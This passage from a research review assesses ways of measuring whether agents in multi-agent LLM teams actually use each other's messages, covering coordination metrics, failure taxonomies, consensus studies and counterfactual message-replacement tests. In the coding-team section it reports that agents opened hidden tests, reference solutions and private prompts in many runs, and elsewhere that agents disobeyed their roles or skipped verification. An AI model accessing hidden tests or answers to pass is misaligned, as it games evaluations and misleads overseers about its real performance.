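The definition of illusory coordination sets no numerical limits for "high" and "low". In their tables, however, So and colleagues shade accuracy as a successful transfer when it reaches 95% of the best result on that benchmark, and they shade an internal score when it reaches 70% of the row's maximum. Under these limits, 14 of the 30 transfers between single domains succeed on accuracy, and all of those except the multi-hop topology on detective questions count as illusory coordination. The multi-hop topology would even count as illusory on its own benchmark, where it had the best accuracy of any topology but a role alignment of only 0.38 and a connection significance of 0.15.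 Because the label applies to nearly every success, it is of little use for telling sound teams from unsound ones.

### Failures in the transcripts

So and colleagues also looked for signs of poor cooperation in the text of the runs, using the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) (Cemri and colleagues, 2025). MAST has 14 types of failure in three groups: faults in system design, misalignment between agents, and missing or bad checks of the result. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it organizes 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven frameworks.

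A larger model, GPT-oss-120B, read 100 logs of teams after transfer and assigned each log to one or more MAST categories. So and colleagues considered six of the failure types to be related to roles or connections, and these made up 59.1% of the failures. According to the project page, agents disobeyed their role in 15.2% of the failures, omitted verification or did it incorrectly in 10.1%, drifted from the task in 9.0%, violated the task's instructions in 8.9%, repeated steps in 8.7% and ignored another agent's input in 7.2%.

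Ignored input is the only one of the six that necessarily involves an unused message. Repeating a step may mean an agent disregarded earlier work, but an agent working alone can also repeat itself, skip a check or return an answer in the wrong form. The 59.1% figure therefore counts many kinds of problems in teams, and a much smaller part of it concerns communication.

It also isn't clear how many of these failures the change of domain caused, because So and colleagues don't give the same count for teams working in their own domain. Such failures are common in any case. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in MAST's original analysis of more than 200 traces, 41.8% of failures were specification issues, 36.9% were misalignment between agents and 21.3% were verification failures. These broad groups can't be compared directly with the six selected types, but they show that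 teams can fail in these ways without being given a task from another domain. So and colleagues also relied on one model's judgement for their labels and report no comparison with human readers.

### Correlations and swapped parts

The paper reports two further tests of how the internal scores and the parts of a topology relate to accuracy. The first calculates Pearson correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line. In the second, So and colleagues replaced either the links or the roles in the topology built for a benchmark with those from topologies for other domains, leaving the rest unchanged. The last two columns give the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

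| Benchmark | Accuracy and connection significance | Accuracy and role alignment | Foreign links | Foreign roles |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CaseHOLD | 0.000 | −0.007 | −0.62 | −15.24 |
| COM² | 0.045 | −0.035 | +2.78 | −13.40 |
| MuSiQue | 0.123 | 0.003 | −5.36 | −9.96 |
| SciBench | −0.039 | 0.084 | −0.21 | −8.61 |
| TheoremQA | −0.081 | 0.113 | −2.54 | −12.16 |
| StrategyQA | 0.067 | −0.096 | −1.50 | −18.61 |

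The largest correlation between accuracy and connection significance is 0.123, on MuSiQue. Squaring it shows that connection significance accounts for about 1.5% of the variance in accuracy there, and it accounts for less on every other benchmark. Several of the correlations are statistically significant, but with thousands of data points even a negligible correlation can be significant.

So and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to whether agents cooperate. That would follow if the internal scores measured cooperation well. If the scores mostly reflected the length and subject of the texts, or the judge's opinion of the role descriptions, the correlations would also be close to zero. The correlations fit both explanations, so they aren't evidence that the scores detect something accuracy misses.

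Pooling data from different topologies may also have distorted the correlations. The paper doesn't state exactly which results went into each correlation, but the reported significance levels are consistent with using one value per question for each of the seven topologies. If so, the science and mathematics correlations include the commonsense topology, whose connection significance on those benchmarks is at least 90% of its maximum even though few of its answers are right. A single agent with an unsuitable output format could then partly explain the negative correlations on both benchmarks.

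The swap is better evidence because it shows the effect of changing the team. Foreign links lowered the score by 1.24 points on average and foreign roles lowered it by 13.00, from which So and colleagues infer that roles are more specific to the task than links. The average for links includes COM², where the team scored 2.78 points higher with foreign links than with the ones AgentDropout had chosen.

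One of the foreign role sets belongs to the commonsense topology, which may exaggerate the drop in accuracy from foreign roles. For the swap, So and colleagues publish only averages, but in several cases these are almost the same as the results for complete foreign topologies. On legal questions, the team with foreign roles scored 48.3%, and the five foreign topologies average 48.2%. Most of that loss comes from the commonsense topology, which scored 0.6%. Without it, the other four average 60.2%, which is 3.4 points below the legal topology instead of 15.3. The large effect of foreign roles may therefore be due largely to one final agent that can only answer true or false, so the effect should not be taken as a measure of how much a division of labour helps.

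### The conflict over MuSiQue

On MuSiQue, the score fell by 5.36 points with foreign links, or about 22 of the 405 questions. The three runs with the original topology scored 58.0%, 58.3% and 58.8%, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the loss. Who receives whose messages evidently matters more on this benchmark than on the others.

Yet the internal scores on MuSiQue are among the lowest in the study. Four of the seven topologies have their lowest connection significance of the six benchmarks on MuSiQue. All seven have their lowest role alignment there, and for five of them that score is 7% or less of their maximum. These scores alone would suggest that the links matter least on MuSiQue, but the swap shows the opposite.

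One possible reason is that the documents are long and the encoder reads only the beginning of a long text. Another is that several agents in the multi-hop team return only a one-word verdict or the name of the answer, which lowers both scores even if the agents made good use of what they received.

So and colleagues point out that MuSiQue also has the strongest correlation between connection significance and accuracy, which agrees with the result of the swap. Differences in the score between MuSiQue questions may contain a little information about useful messages, while the low average comes from the type of text. But a developer diagnosing a team would look at the average.

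A second conflict is between base models. With GPT-oss-20B, the multi-hop topology has positive connection significance on all six benchmarks, and So and colleagues count it among the topologies that use messages robustly. With Qwen3, the topology optimized on the same benchmark has negative connection significance on all six. They cite this as quantitative evidence of illusory coordination, including a value of −0.92 on commonsense questions. But its accuracy on those questions was only 13.2%, even though every answer is yes or no. This case therefore doesn't meet their own condition of high accuracy.

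The two sets of runs use different models for the agents, and AgentDropout may have kept different links in each. In only one set, the model that judges the messages also generated them. Without the raw scores or the separate verdicts, we can't tell which of these differences reversed the sign. But a result that reverses when the base model changes can't depend on the links and roles alone.

The mixture of domains is also an unreliable remedy. So and colleagues present it as promising, and with GPT-oss-20B it gave good accuracy in all domains. With Qwen3, however, the mixture topology scored 5.6% on science, although its connection significance there was 90% of its maximum.

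### Whether individual models did the work

So and colleagues attribute successful transfers to "the brute-force reasoning of individual LLMs". On the project page they describe systems in which one strong model ends up doing the work while the other agents produce irrelevant or misleading messages. The transcripts include examples of this. When the legal team received a physics problem about an engine, the LegalTextExtractor tried to calculate the efficiency, the HoldingSelector later solved the problem from scratch, and the final answer was right.

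The obvious test of this explanation is to give the same questions to one GPT-oss-20B agent, but the study contains no such run. The original papers on both algorithms included a single-agent run on their own benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues, for example, compared AFlow's 80.3% with 72.8% for a direct call to the same model.

The AFlow results come closest to a substitute. The prompt AFlow found for the legal domain is "Solve it." So and colleagues remark that the simple prompts for the legal and detective domains generalized well without complex collaboration. With GPT-oss-20B, the legal AFlow workflow scored 40.8% on science, compared with 41.8% for the legal AgentDropout team. The two were within 3 points of each other on five of the six benchmarks, as would be expected if the team's messages added little.

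On MuSiQue the AgentDropout team beat the simple legal AFlow workflow by 9.8 points (57.4% to 47.6%). This was the team's largest gain over that workflow, but its connection significance on the benchmark was strongly negative, one of its worst scores for cooperation. With Qwen3 the order reversed, and the AFlow workflow led (45.4% to 36.8%).

The comparison makes the explanation plausible for most of the benchmarks, but it can't replace a run with one agent and one call. The published prompt does not show the program around it, which could send "Solve it." to the model several times and take a vote. The three training runs may also have produced different workflows.

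So and colleagues stop short of calling all collaboration illusory. They also note that they tested two algorithms with small training sets and no agents that use tools or browse the web, and they warn that other systems may behave differently. Those caveats concern systems they didn't test, but their claim about individual models also needs evidence from the settings they did test. Having one agent answer the 552 science questions would provide much of that evidence. A score near 42% would mean that the legal team had gained nothing from its five roles and their messages. A much lower score would mean that the team had added something, either through the messages or through more attempts at the problem.

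## Signs of coordination in records of team behaviour

Connection significance infers influence from how similar two texts are. Other possible signs that messages mattered are the number of messages the agents sent, a judge's rating of the conversation, growing similarity between the agents' outputs, and statistical dependence between their behaviour. Like connection significance, most of these measures use only the logs of finished runs, so they usually don't show what the agents would have done without the messages.

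### Message counts in coding teams

Coding agents leave detailed logs because they exchange messages and edit files through software tools. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) represented 1,902 runs of coding teams as networks. The nodes are agents and files, and each message, file write or file read is a link labelled with its time, its size and the number of tokens used. The teams ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and a run succeeded only if the finished program passed every test in a fixed set.

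The two main tasks were both synthetic. In the distributed task, the agents held different parts of the specification for one function and had to combine them. In the chained task, each agent was responsible for one or more consecutive steps of a calculation, and the agents had to agree on what one step passed to the next.

The number of messages rose steeply with team size. In one set of runs on the distributed task, teams of two, four and eight agents sent an average of 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages. On the chained task, doubling the team nearly quadrupled the number of messages. But all 30 distributed runs passed the tests, so the larger teams' extra messages can't have raised the success rate.

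Much of the growth came from first contacts, which Destefanis and Aste call introductions. A team of eight has 56 possible pairs of sender and receiver, so introductions could account for at most 56 of the 71 messages, or nearly 80%. The average number of messages per pair fell from about three in teams of two to 1.27 in teams of eight. Introductions tended to come early, although the timing varied. In one collection of eight-agent runs, 90% of the pairs that would ever communicate had done so by a fifth of the way through the messaging period. In another, it took about three fifths. The networks don't include the content of messages, so an introduction could be just a greeting or contain the one fact the receiver lacked.

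Agents with nothing to contribute often sent the most messages. The distributed task has four parts, so in a team of eight, four agents hold no part of the specification. These four sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. Message counts also vary for no apparent reason. With the same model, prompts and settings, one collection averaged 31.4 messages per run and its repeat averaged 2.0.

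Destefanis and Aste compared individual runs and found that those with more messages failed more often and lasted longer, while those with more file reading succeeded more often. These relationships explained only about a tenth of the variation. They also don't show that messages cause failure, since a team in trouble has more to discuss.

An eight-step invoice calculation shows that agents can discuss a problem without resolving it. Teams of two and four agents succeeded in nine of ten runs, but teams of eight, with one step per agent, failed all ten. In the eight-agent teams, one agent was told to pass on the tax unrounded, and the next was told to round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, a single agent had both instructions and could reconcile them. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run and sent more messages than the four-agent teams, but never settled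 how to do it.

A team can also succeed by using information that its agents never sent in messages. In the main experiments, agents opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs, the hidden tests in 234 and the reference solution in 77. Destefanis and Aste therefore repeated some of the conditions with harmless decoys in place of these files. In the repeat runs where two agents held conflicting rules, requiring the team to coordinate through shared files cut messages from 134 to 26 per run. The success rate hardly changed, at 49 of 62 runs without the requirement and 48 of 60 with it. A low message count can therefore mean that the agents coordinated in another way, such as through shared files.

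Message counts also don't show whose work ended up in the result. *OpenCollab* (2026) traces a run in which one agent sent the same task to two coders. Every line of the graded code came from the first, although the second independently wrote an equivalent fix. In another run, the agent briefed both coders but then made the change itself. It ran out of budget before submitting anything, and the coders started only after that.

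Labelling what agents do with information gives a more specific sign. *AECP* (2026) used a language model to read the full records of coding teams on 104 tasks and mark a turn as repeated exploration if the agent looked up something a teammate had already found. The researchers checked 50 flagged events by hand, including some of another type, and confirmed them all. This suggests that the flags are reliable, but it doesn't show how many cases the model missed. Repeated exploration may also occur either because the first agent never sent what it found or because the second ignored it.

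Destefanis and Aste's method needs only recorded messages and tool calls, so it should also work on logs from deployed products. Such logs would cover more realistic work than two synthetic tasks, but we still couldn't tell from them what an agent would have done if another agent hadn't contacted it.

### Asking a judge to rate the conversation

A researcher can have a model rate messages instead of counting them. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this in six scenarios, which include writing research proposals, building in Minecraft and playing the deception game Werewolf. An LLM judge receives information such as the task description, the agents' profiles and their messages, and rates the communication on a five-point scale. It also rates the agents' planning. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20 in the main results.

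A team that doesn't communicate automatically gets zero for communication. This makes any comparison with a single agent unfair, because a single agent has nobody to talk to. Zhu and colleagues found that the coordination score improved significantly from one agent to three, but some of that improvement comes from the scoring rule.

Models with high coordination scores do not reliably get good results. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest coordination score of five models, 75.00, and the lowest task score, 0.21. GPT-4o-mini had the best task score, 33.60, with a coordination score of 61.50. In the coding scenario, the models' ranking by coordination is the exact reverse of their ranking by task score. With only five models this could be chance, but weaker models may also have more problems to discuss.

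Zhu and colleagues nevertheless call the coordination score a good indicator of task success because, they say, one model has both the highest coordination score and the highest task score in three scenarios. Their published figures show this in only two, Bargaining and Werewolf.

They compared the judge with people only in Werewolf, where six annotators rated 60 tasks, two people to a task. Each model's average communication ratings, out of five, were as follows.

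| Model | People | LLM judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.94 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.19 | 3.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.62 | 3.00 |

Zhu and colleagues report that human and judge scores differ by at most 0.38, but for GPT-4o-mini they differ by 0.61. People rated that model almost a full point above Llama-3.1-8B, while the judge rated the two equally. Even closer agreement would not be evidence of influence, because the annotators got the same instructions and information as the judge. They could assess whether a message seemed clear and relevant, but not whether it changed what another agent did.

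### Outputs that grow alike

If agents persuade one another, their outputs should become more similar. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, looked for this in 7,500 simulated discussions. Groups of two, three or five models had to agree on a short label for the theme of an online comment. Each model proposed a label and then revised it over one to five rounds, reading one-sentence summaries of the earlier turns.

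The researchers measured shared wording with ROUGE, a family of scores that are higher when two texts have more words or word sequences in common. With one of the prompts, groups of five averaged 0.62 after one round and 0.72 after four. But groups of two with the same prompt scored 0.77 after one round and 0.69 after five.

They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the labels' embeddings, roughly the number of independent ways the labels vary. In groups of three and five, the estimate fell over the rounds, most sharply between the initial labels and the first exchange. Cosine similarity rose only slightly overall, so how much the groups seem to converge depends on the measure.

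The timing of the drop suggests that reading each other's summaries had an effect, but the first exchange was also each model's first chance to revise. Models might settle on stock phrases because they keep rewriting a short label for the same comment. The exploring agents described earlier converged without any messages. The experiment varied group size, number of rounds and prompt, but the models in every group saw each other's summaries. A control group that revised its labels for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's would show how much convergence happens without sharing.

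Parfenova and colleagues go further and describe some models as more influential than others. They measure influence as the cosine similarity between a model's label and another model's label from the previous round. By this measure, Llama 3.3 became more influential partway through the discussions.

However, as with connection significance, this similarity may have a common cause, because all the models are labelling the same comment. A model that tends to choose typical labels will appear influential under this measure even if no other model reads its messages. Copying also does not necessarily show persuasion, because a model can repeat another's phrase without changing its judgement of the comment.

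### Starting the same group from different opinions

A group can also reach consensus because all its members already lean towards the same answer. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tests for this by starting groups from different opinions. If the agents average their views, a group that starts higher should end higher. If the model's prior belief decides the outcome, every group should end with the same opinion.

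The test uses opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. In Yang's mathematical model, an agent's new opinion is a weighted average of three things: its neighbours' current opinions, with weight *γ*; the model's prior belief *p*, with weight *η*; and the agent's own starting opinion, with the remaining weight. If all agents have equal influence and the group's average starts at *m*₀, it settles at

*m*\* = (1 − *κ*) × *m*₀ + *κ* × *p*, where *κ* = *η* / (1 − *γ*)

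The number *κ* is the share of the final average that comes from the prior. For example, if *γ* is 0.5 and *η* is 0.25, then *κ* is 0.5. Suppose the model's prior is 20, and one group starts with an average of 30 and another with 70. The table shows each group's final average.

| | Averaging only (*κ* = 0) | Mixed (*κ* = 0.5) | Prior only (*κ* = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group that starts at 30 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
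| Group that starts at 70 | 70 | 45 | 20 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average bias | 0 | −15 | −30 |

The slope is the change in the final average for each one-point difference in the starting average. In the mixed case, the groups start 40 points apart and end 20 points apart, so the slope is 0.5. The bias is the final average minus the starting average. A single group that started at 20 would end at 20 in all three cases, so the test needs groups with different starting averages.

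Yang ran it with four models on six claims. On debatable topics such as remote work and nuclear power, the groups ended close to where they had started, with biases of at most 1.5 points. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the bias was about −46 points for Claude and GPT-5.5, −18 for DeepSeek and almost zero for Gemini. The formula fits Claude's result well. Claude's slope was close to zero, its prior was about 2 and the starting averages had a mean of about 48, which predicts a bias of −46.

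When the prior is near zero, opinions on a false claim might pile up at the bottom of the scale for some reason other than the prior. Yang therefore also used facts whose answers lie inside the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Groups of Qwen agents moved towards 71 whether they started at 15 or at 90, and their slope was 0.00. GPT-5.5 and Claude had slopes of 0.10 and 0.07. DeepSeek and Gemini had slopes of 1.01, so their final averages depended almost entirely on where they began.

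Yang classes a slope near 1 with little bias as genuine averaging. But agents that never changed their opinions would give the same result, because the group's average would stay the same, so a researcher also has to check that the agents' opinions moved closer together. In Yang's six-agent discussions with written arguments, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 agents converged, while groups of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen agents remained far apart.

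A slope near zero is also ambiguous. It shows that the starting opinions didn't determine the outcome, but the exchange may still have done so. In the mathematical model of *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), each conversation between two agents shifts the group's average slightly in one direction. These shifts add up until the group is highly confident, even if the claim is false. The starting opinions affect only how long this takes, so the final belief would not depend on them, even though the conversations produced it.

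Other experiments suggest that priors and messages together affect what groups agree on. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) attributes biased agreement to each agent's own bias combined with its tendency to conform, and reports that mixing different agents reduces such agreement. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), biases from training strongly influenced the opinions groups reached, but groups with more links between agents converged faster, which a shared prior alone would not explain.

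Yang also tested whether the influence was social. DeepSeek moved its answer by 0.47 points for each point of change in a number presented as a neighbour's opinion, and by 0.50 points when the number had no connection to another agent. For Claude the figures were 0.11 and 0.09. In this task the agents responded to the number itself, largely regardless of whether it came from another agent.

### Dependence without messages

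Statistical dependence between agents can also look like communication. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) introduces tests for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. Riedl applied them to a guessing game in which ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50 and the total has to match a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't exchange messages, see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth around the target, so they have to respond differently from one another to succeed.

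One of the tests uses mutual information, written *I*(*A*; *B*), which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. It is zero when the two are independent. For a group of *n* agents, the synergy score is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − [*I*(*X*₁,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)]

Here *V*ₜ is the group's error in round *t*, and *X*₁,ₜ to *X*ₙ,ₜ are the agents' individual guesses, adjusted for an equal share of the target. The score is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate predictive power is added up.

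In a simpler case, two agents each pick "high" or "low" at random, *V* records whether they picked the same, and *V* keeps its value in the next round. Neither pick alone predicts that value, but the two together predict it perfectly, so the score is 1 bit. Now suppose the agents always make the same pick and *V* is that pick. Either pick alone predicts the next value perfectly, so the score is 1 − 2, or −1. Even perfect alignment can therefore give a negative score, because the formula subtracts the same information once for every agent that has it.

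Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents and compared their scores with scores from shuffled versions of the same data. About 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but the combined evidence from all groups was highly significant. The test therefore gives some evidence of synergy across the whole collection but is a poor way to diagnose a single team.

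A second test, of pairs of agents, found significant synergy in about 32% of the groups, but its results depended on the baseline. In a stricter version, Riedl removed the pattern expected from agents that independently follow the feedback and sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two. Only the groups prompted to consider what others might do still showed significant synergy. Their overall success rate did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

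These agents sent no messages, so any dependence between them must have come from something else. They shared a model, similar instructions and the same feedback. Each guess could also affect the other agents indirectly, by changing the total and therefore the next "too high" or "too low". Teams that exchange messages usually have such common causes too, so to attribute synergy to messages, a researcher would have to run the same team with the messages blocked and see whether the score falls.

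## How to test a message by replacing it

A researcher can find out what a receiver would have written after a different message by running the receiver again with the same model, role prompt, question and settings, and changing only the message. If the output differs by more than it would between two runs with the same message, the message affected the output.

In the Mozart team, a researcher could change the fact finder's note from "Mozart died in Vienna" to "Mozart died in Salzburg". If the reasoner now names the Salzach, the river that flows through Salzburg, it used the note. If it still names the Danube, it probably relied on what it learned in training. Both runs contain the same question, so the question can't explain a difference between their answers, and the experiment avoids the common-cause problem of similarity scores.

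Zhang and Emu add the condition that the researcher must change only the message and leave every other route between the agents as it was. If a coding agent sends a fact in a message and also writes it to a shared file, the receiver can still find the fact in the file after the researcher replaces the message. The message would then look unimportant even if the receiver normally relies on it.

### Agents that signal to nobody

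The experiment comes from research on small neural networks that learn by trial and error what to send each other. Lowe and colleagues gave positive signaling and positive listening formal definitions. Signaling is a statistical dependence between an agent's messages and its observations or actions. An agent listens if there is some message *m* for which

‖*π*(*o*, *m*) − *π*(*o*, 0)‖ > 0

Here *π* is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), *o* is what it observes, 0 is an empty message of zeros, and the bars denote the distance between the resulting courses of action. Lowe and colleagues concede that nearly any agent able to communicate meets these definitions to some degree, so researchers have to measure how much an agent signals or listens.

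The listening definition compares a message only with silence. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) therefore proposes a stricter version, in which the agent's response to a message must differ from its response to at least *s* other messages. A receiver that takes one action in silence and the same other action after every message meets the original definition, but fails the stricter one when *s* is above 1.

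Lowe and colleagues tested the difference between signaling and listening in simple games. Two agents each choose one of 2, 4 or 8 actions, and each agent has a payoff table that gives its reward for every pair of actions. Both agents see both tables, which contain new random numbers in every round. Before acting, the agents take turns sending one of 4, 6 or 10 symbols. Their interests only partly overlap, but an agent that knows what the other will do can choose a better action.

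After training, the symbols predicted the sender's next action. The researchers measured this relationship with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its action. They then changed parts of the training to find out what caused the relationship.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Receiver gets a random symbol instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
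| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

In the second row, no message ever reached the other agent, yet the agents still signaled as much as before and earned about the same rewards as in normal training. Usefulness to a listener therefore can't explain why the signals developed.

The last two rows suggest the cause. Normally, one network produces both the action and the message. To choose good actions, the network has to sort the games in its shared layers by which action is best. The message output reads from the same layers, so its symbols vary with the action even if that output is untrained. With separate networks, most of the relationship between symbol and action disappears.

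The receivers had little reason to use the messages. When the researchers trained another network to predict an agent's action, it did about as well without the message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained most of the relevant information. Language model agents that all read the same question are in a similar position.

### How a listener can show no correlation

A researcher might test whether one agent listens to another by checking whether its actions correlate with the other's messages. But there may be no correlation even when the receiver follows every message. Suppose a fact checker sends "VERIFIED" or "FAILED" to an agent that has drafted a yes-or-no answer. The agent keeps its draft after "VERIFIED" and reverses it after "FAILED". If half the drafts are "yes", the results for 200 questions could be as follows.

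| Message | Final answer "yes" | Final answer "no" |
|---|---:|---:|
| VERIFIED | 50 | 50 |
| FAILED | 50 | 50 |

The message completely determines the answer to any single question, even though the two are unrelated across all questions. Lowe and colleagues make the same point about their games. Even if one agent always announces its action truthfully and the other always picks the best reply, the average correlation between announcement and reply is zero when the payoffs are random, because the best reply to a given announcement depends on that round's payoffs.

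The solution is to compare different messages for the same question and to average only afterwards.

### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues do this with the causal influence of communication (CIC). For one situation, such as one question, it is

CIC = Σₘ *p*(*m*) Σₐ *p*(*a*|*m*) × log₂[*p*(*a*|*m*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *p*(*m*) is the probability that the sender produces message *m*, and *p*(*a*|*m*) is the probability that the receiver takes action *a* after the researcher gives it that message. *p*(*a*) is the average of *p*(*a*|*m*) over all messages, weighted by *p*(*m*). With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

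Suppose a sender is equally likely to send either of two messages. After one, the receiver answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and after the other with probability 0.1. The average probability is 0.5. The first message contributes

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53

The other message also contributes 0.53 bits by symmetry, so the average is 0.53 bits. CIC would be 1 bit if the messages fully determined the answer and zero if the receiver ignored them. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would give only 0.03 bits.

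In the games, Lowe and colleagues found that changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of the games with two actions, 98% of those with four and 99.9% of those with eight. They list the minimums as 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303 rather than zero. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols, so the published values seem to include an added constant, which would make only their distance from the minimum meaningful. In the games with two actions, the average CIC was 0.022 above the minimum.

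CIC also depends on how often the sender uses each message. If the sender in the example produced the second message only 1% of the time, CIC would fall from 0.53 to about 0.02 bits, although the receiver would respond to that message just as strongly. So an agent that rarely needs to send warnings could have a low average score even if the receiver always acts on them.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the same idea to train agents. They rewarded a sender by the inner sum of the formula, which measures how far the sender's actual message moved the receiver from the receiver's average behaviour. In two games about sharing resources, agents with this reward learned faster than agents with the same channel but no such reward, and they collected more for most of training. Influence was concentrated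 in a few time steps, exceeding its average in fewer than 10% of them.

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages should be helpful, because they trained the receiver only on its own reward and it could ignore useless messages. Agents that responded more to messages did tend to get more reward. This argument doesn't apply to language models that haven't been trained on the task this way. For them, a high CIC shows that messages change what the receiver does, but not whether the change helps.

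### From symbols to language

In the games, a researcher can try all 4, 6 or 10 symbols. A language model can produce too many different messages to try them all, so Zhang and Emu compare the real message with only a few alternatives. They studied agents that pass on internal states (the arrays of numbers that a model computes as it reads) instead of text, but the same comparisons work for text.

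They measure the distance between two sets of predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the CIC formula for two equally likely messages, so the worked example above also illustrates their measure. Their version of positive listening is the average distance between the receiver's predictions with the real message and its predictions with no message. Their version of CIC makes the same comparison, but replaces the real message with one that the sender wrote for another question instead of removing it.

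A receiver that reasons before it answers may begin with the same word whatever message it has read. Zhang and Emu therefore measure the distance both at the first token of the response and along a fixed reference text that they feed to the receiver token by token.

### Choosing the control message

The result depends on what the researcher compares the real message with. A control should remove one possible cause of an improvement and leave the others in place.

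| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Question and role prompt | Content, added text and the work behind it |
| Zeros, noise or scrambled words | Length and place in the input | Meaning and normal form |
| The sender's message for another question | Style, format and approximate length | Content about this question |
| A message the receiver wrote itself | Content about this question and amount of computation | The other agent |

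**No message.** Removing the message shows what the receiver does without the other agent, which a developer needs to know before removing a link. But if the receiver does better with the message, the reason may be the content, the extra text or the chance to work longer on the question, because this control removes all three.

A receiver that has already answered once may also improve just because it answers again. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, control for this by storing each agent's first answer and reasoning and reusing them in every condition. The receiver then revises its stored answer after seeing the sender's full reasoning, only the sender's final answer, or no message. All conditions start from the same answers and include a revision, so the extra attempt can't explain a difference between them. Comparing the full reasoning with the final answer alone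 also shows what the reasoning adds.

Replacing a message with zeros, noise or scrambled words keeps something in its place, but may disturb the receiver for reasons unrelated to the message's content. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so setting a message to zero can make an agent fail even if the message held no useful information. In text, a heading such as "Note from the fact finder" with nothing after it could lead a model to comment on the missing note instead of answering.

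In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) replaced the internal states that one agent passed to another on a set of medical questions. Accuracy with the real states was 14.7 points higher than with zeros, but only 0.4 points higher than with states from a different question. A test that used only zeros would have greatly overstated the value of the content.

**A message for another question.** An other-example message is one that the same sender wrote for a different question, so it has the normal form and isn't an unfamiliar kind of input. Cheng and colleagues shuffle the messages within a batch so that each question gets a message written for a different one. Both conditions then contain the same messages, matched to different questions. Zhang and Emu choose replacement messages of roughly the same length as the original and use four for each question, so that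 the result doesn't depend on one unlucky choice.

However, an irrelevant message can mislead the receiver. If it ends with "The answer is B", a receiver with a different multiple-choice question may choose B. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the receiver was right on 80.8% of science questions with the real message, 72.6% without one and 46.8% with a message for another question. Where possible, the researchers chose that message from a question with a different answer. The real message beat this control by 34 points, but about 26 of those points came from the control lowering accuracy below the no-message result. Researchers should therefore report the no-message result as well.

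A text message about an obviously different subject creates the opposite problem. The receiver may recognize the mismatch and disregard the message, in which case the test doesn't show how it would respond to a plausible but wrong one. Messages about similar questions make the mismatch less obvious, but they are more likely to contain something useful.

In the **self-written message** test, the receiver writes a message for itself, with the same budget as the sender, and then reads it as if it came from another agent. This tests whether the team needed a second agent. When the same model is both sender and receiver, the self-written message will probably lead to similar results to the sender's message, unless the two agents have different prompts or information.

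### Changing only part of a message

Replacing a whole message shows that its content mattered, but not which part. Gazzaev and colleagues also change a single fact on the sender's side, such as Vienna to Salzburg, and check whether the receiver switches to the answer that the new fact implies. Switching to that answer is stronger evidence than switching to just any other answer, because a receiver that was only confused would be unlikely to name the Salzach.

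*LatBridge* (2026) replaces between 10% and 100% of a message with material from a similar task, which shows how quickly performance falls as more of the original content is lost. Zhang and Emu instead start with a message from another example, restore selected parts of the real one, and measure how much of the original effect returns. A researcher could do the same with text, one sentence at a time, although a mixture of two messages may contradict itself.

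### Four accuracies and two identities

CIC measures how much the receiver's predictions change. Zhang and Emu compare accuracy in four conditions to test whether the receiver's answers improve. Suppose a receiver gets the following invented results.

| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| None | 70% |
| Other-example message | 64% |
| Real message | 69% |
| Self-written message | 71% |

The overall effect of communication is 69 − 70, or −1 point. It is the sum of two differences:

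overall effect = other-example effect + content-attributable gain

The other-example effect is the accuracy with an other-example message minus the accuracy with no message, here 64 − 70 = −6. The content-attributable gain is the accuracy with the real message minus the accuracy with an other-example message, here 69 − 64 = +5. Their sum is the overall effect, −6 + 5 = −1. This total understates how much messages affect the receiver, which loses 6 points when it reads a message about a different question and regains 5 when the message is about the right one.

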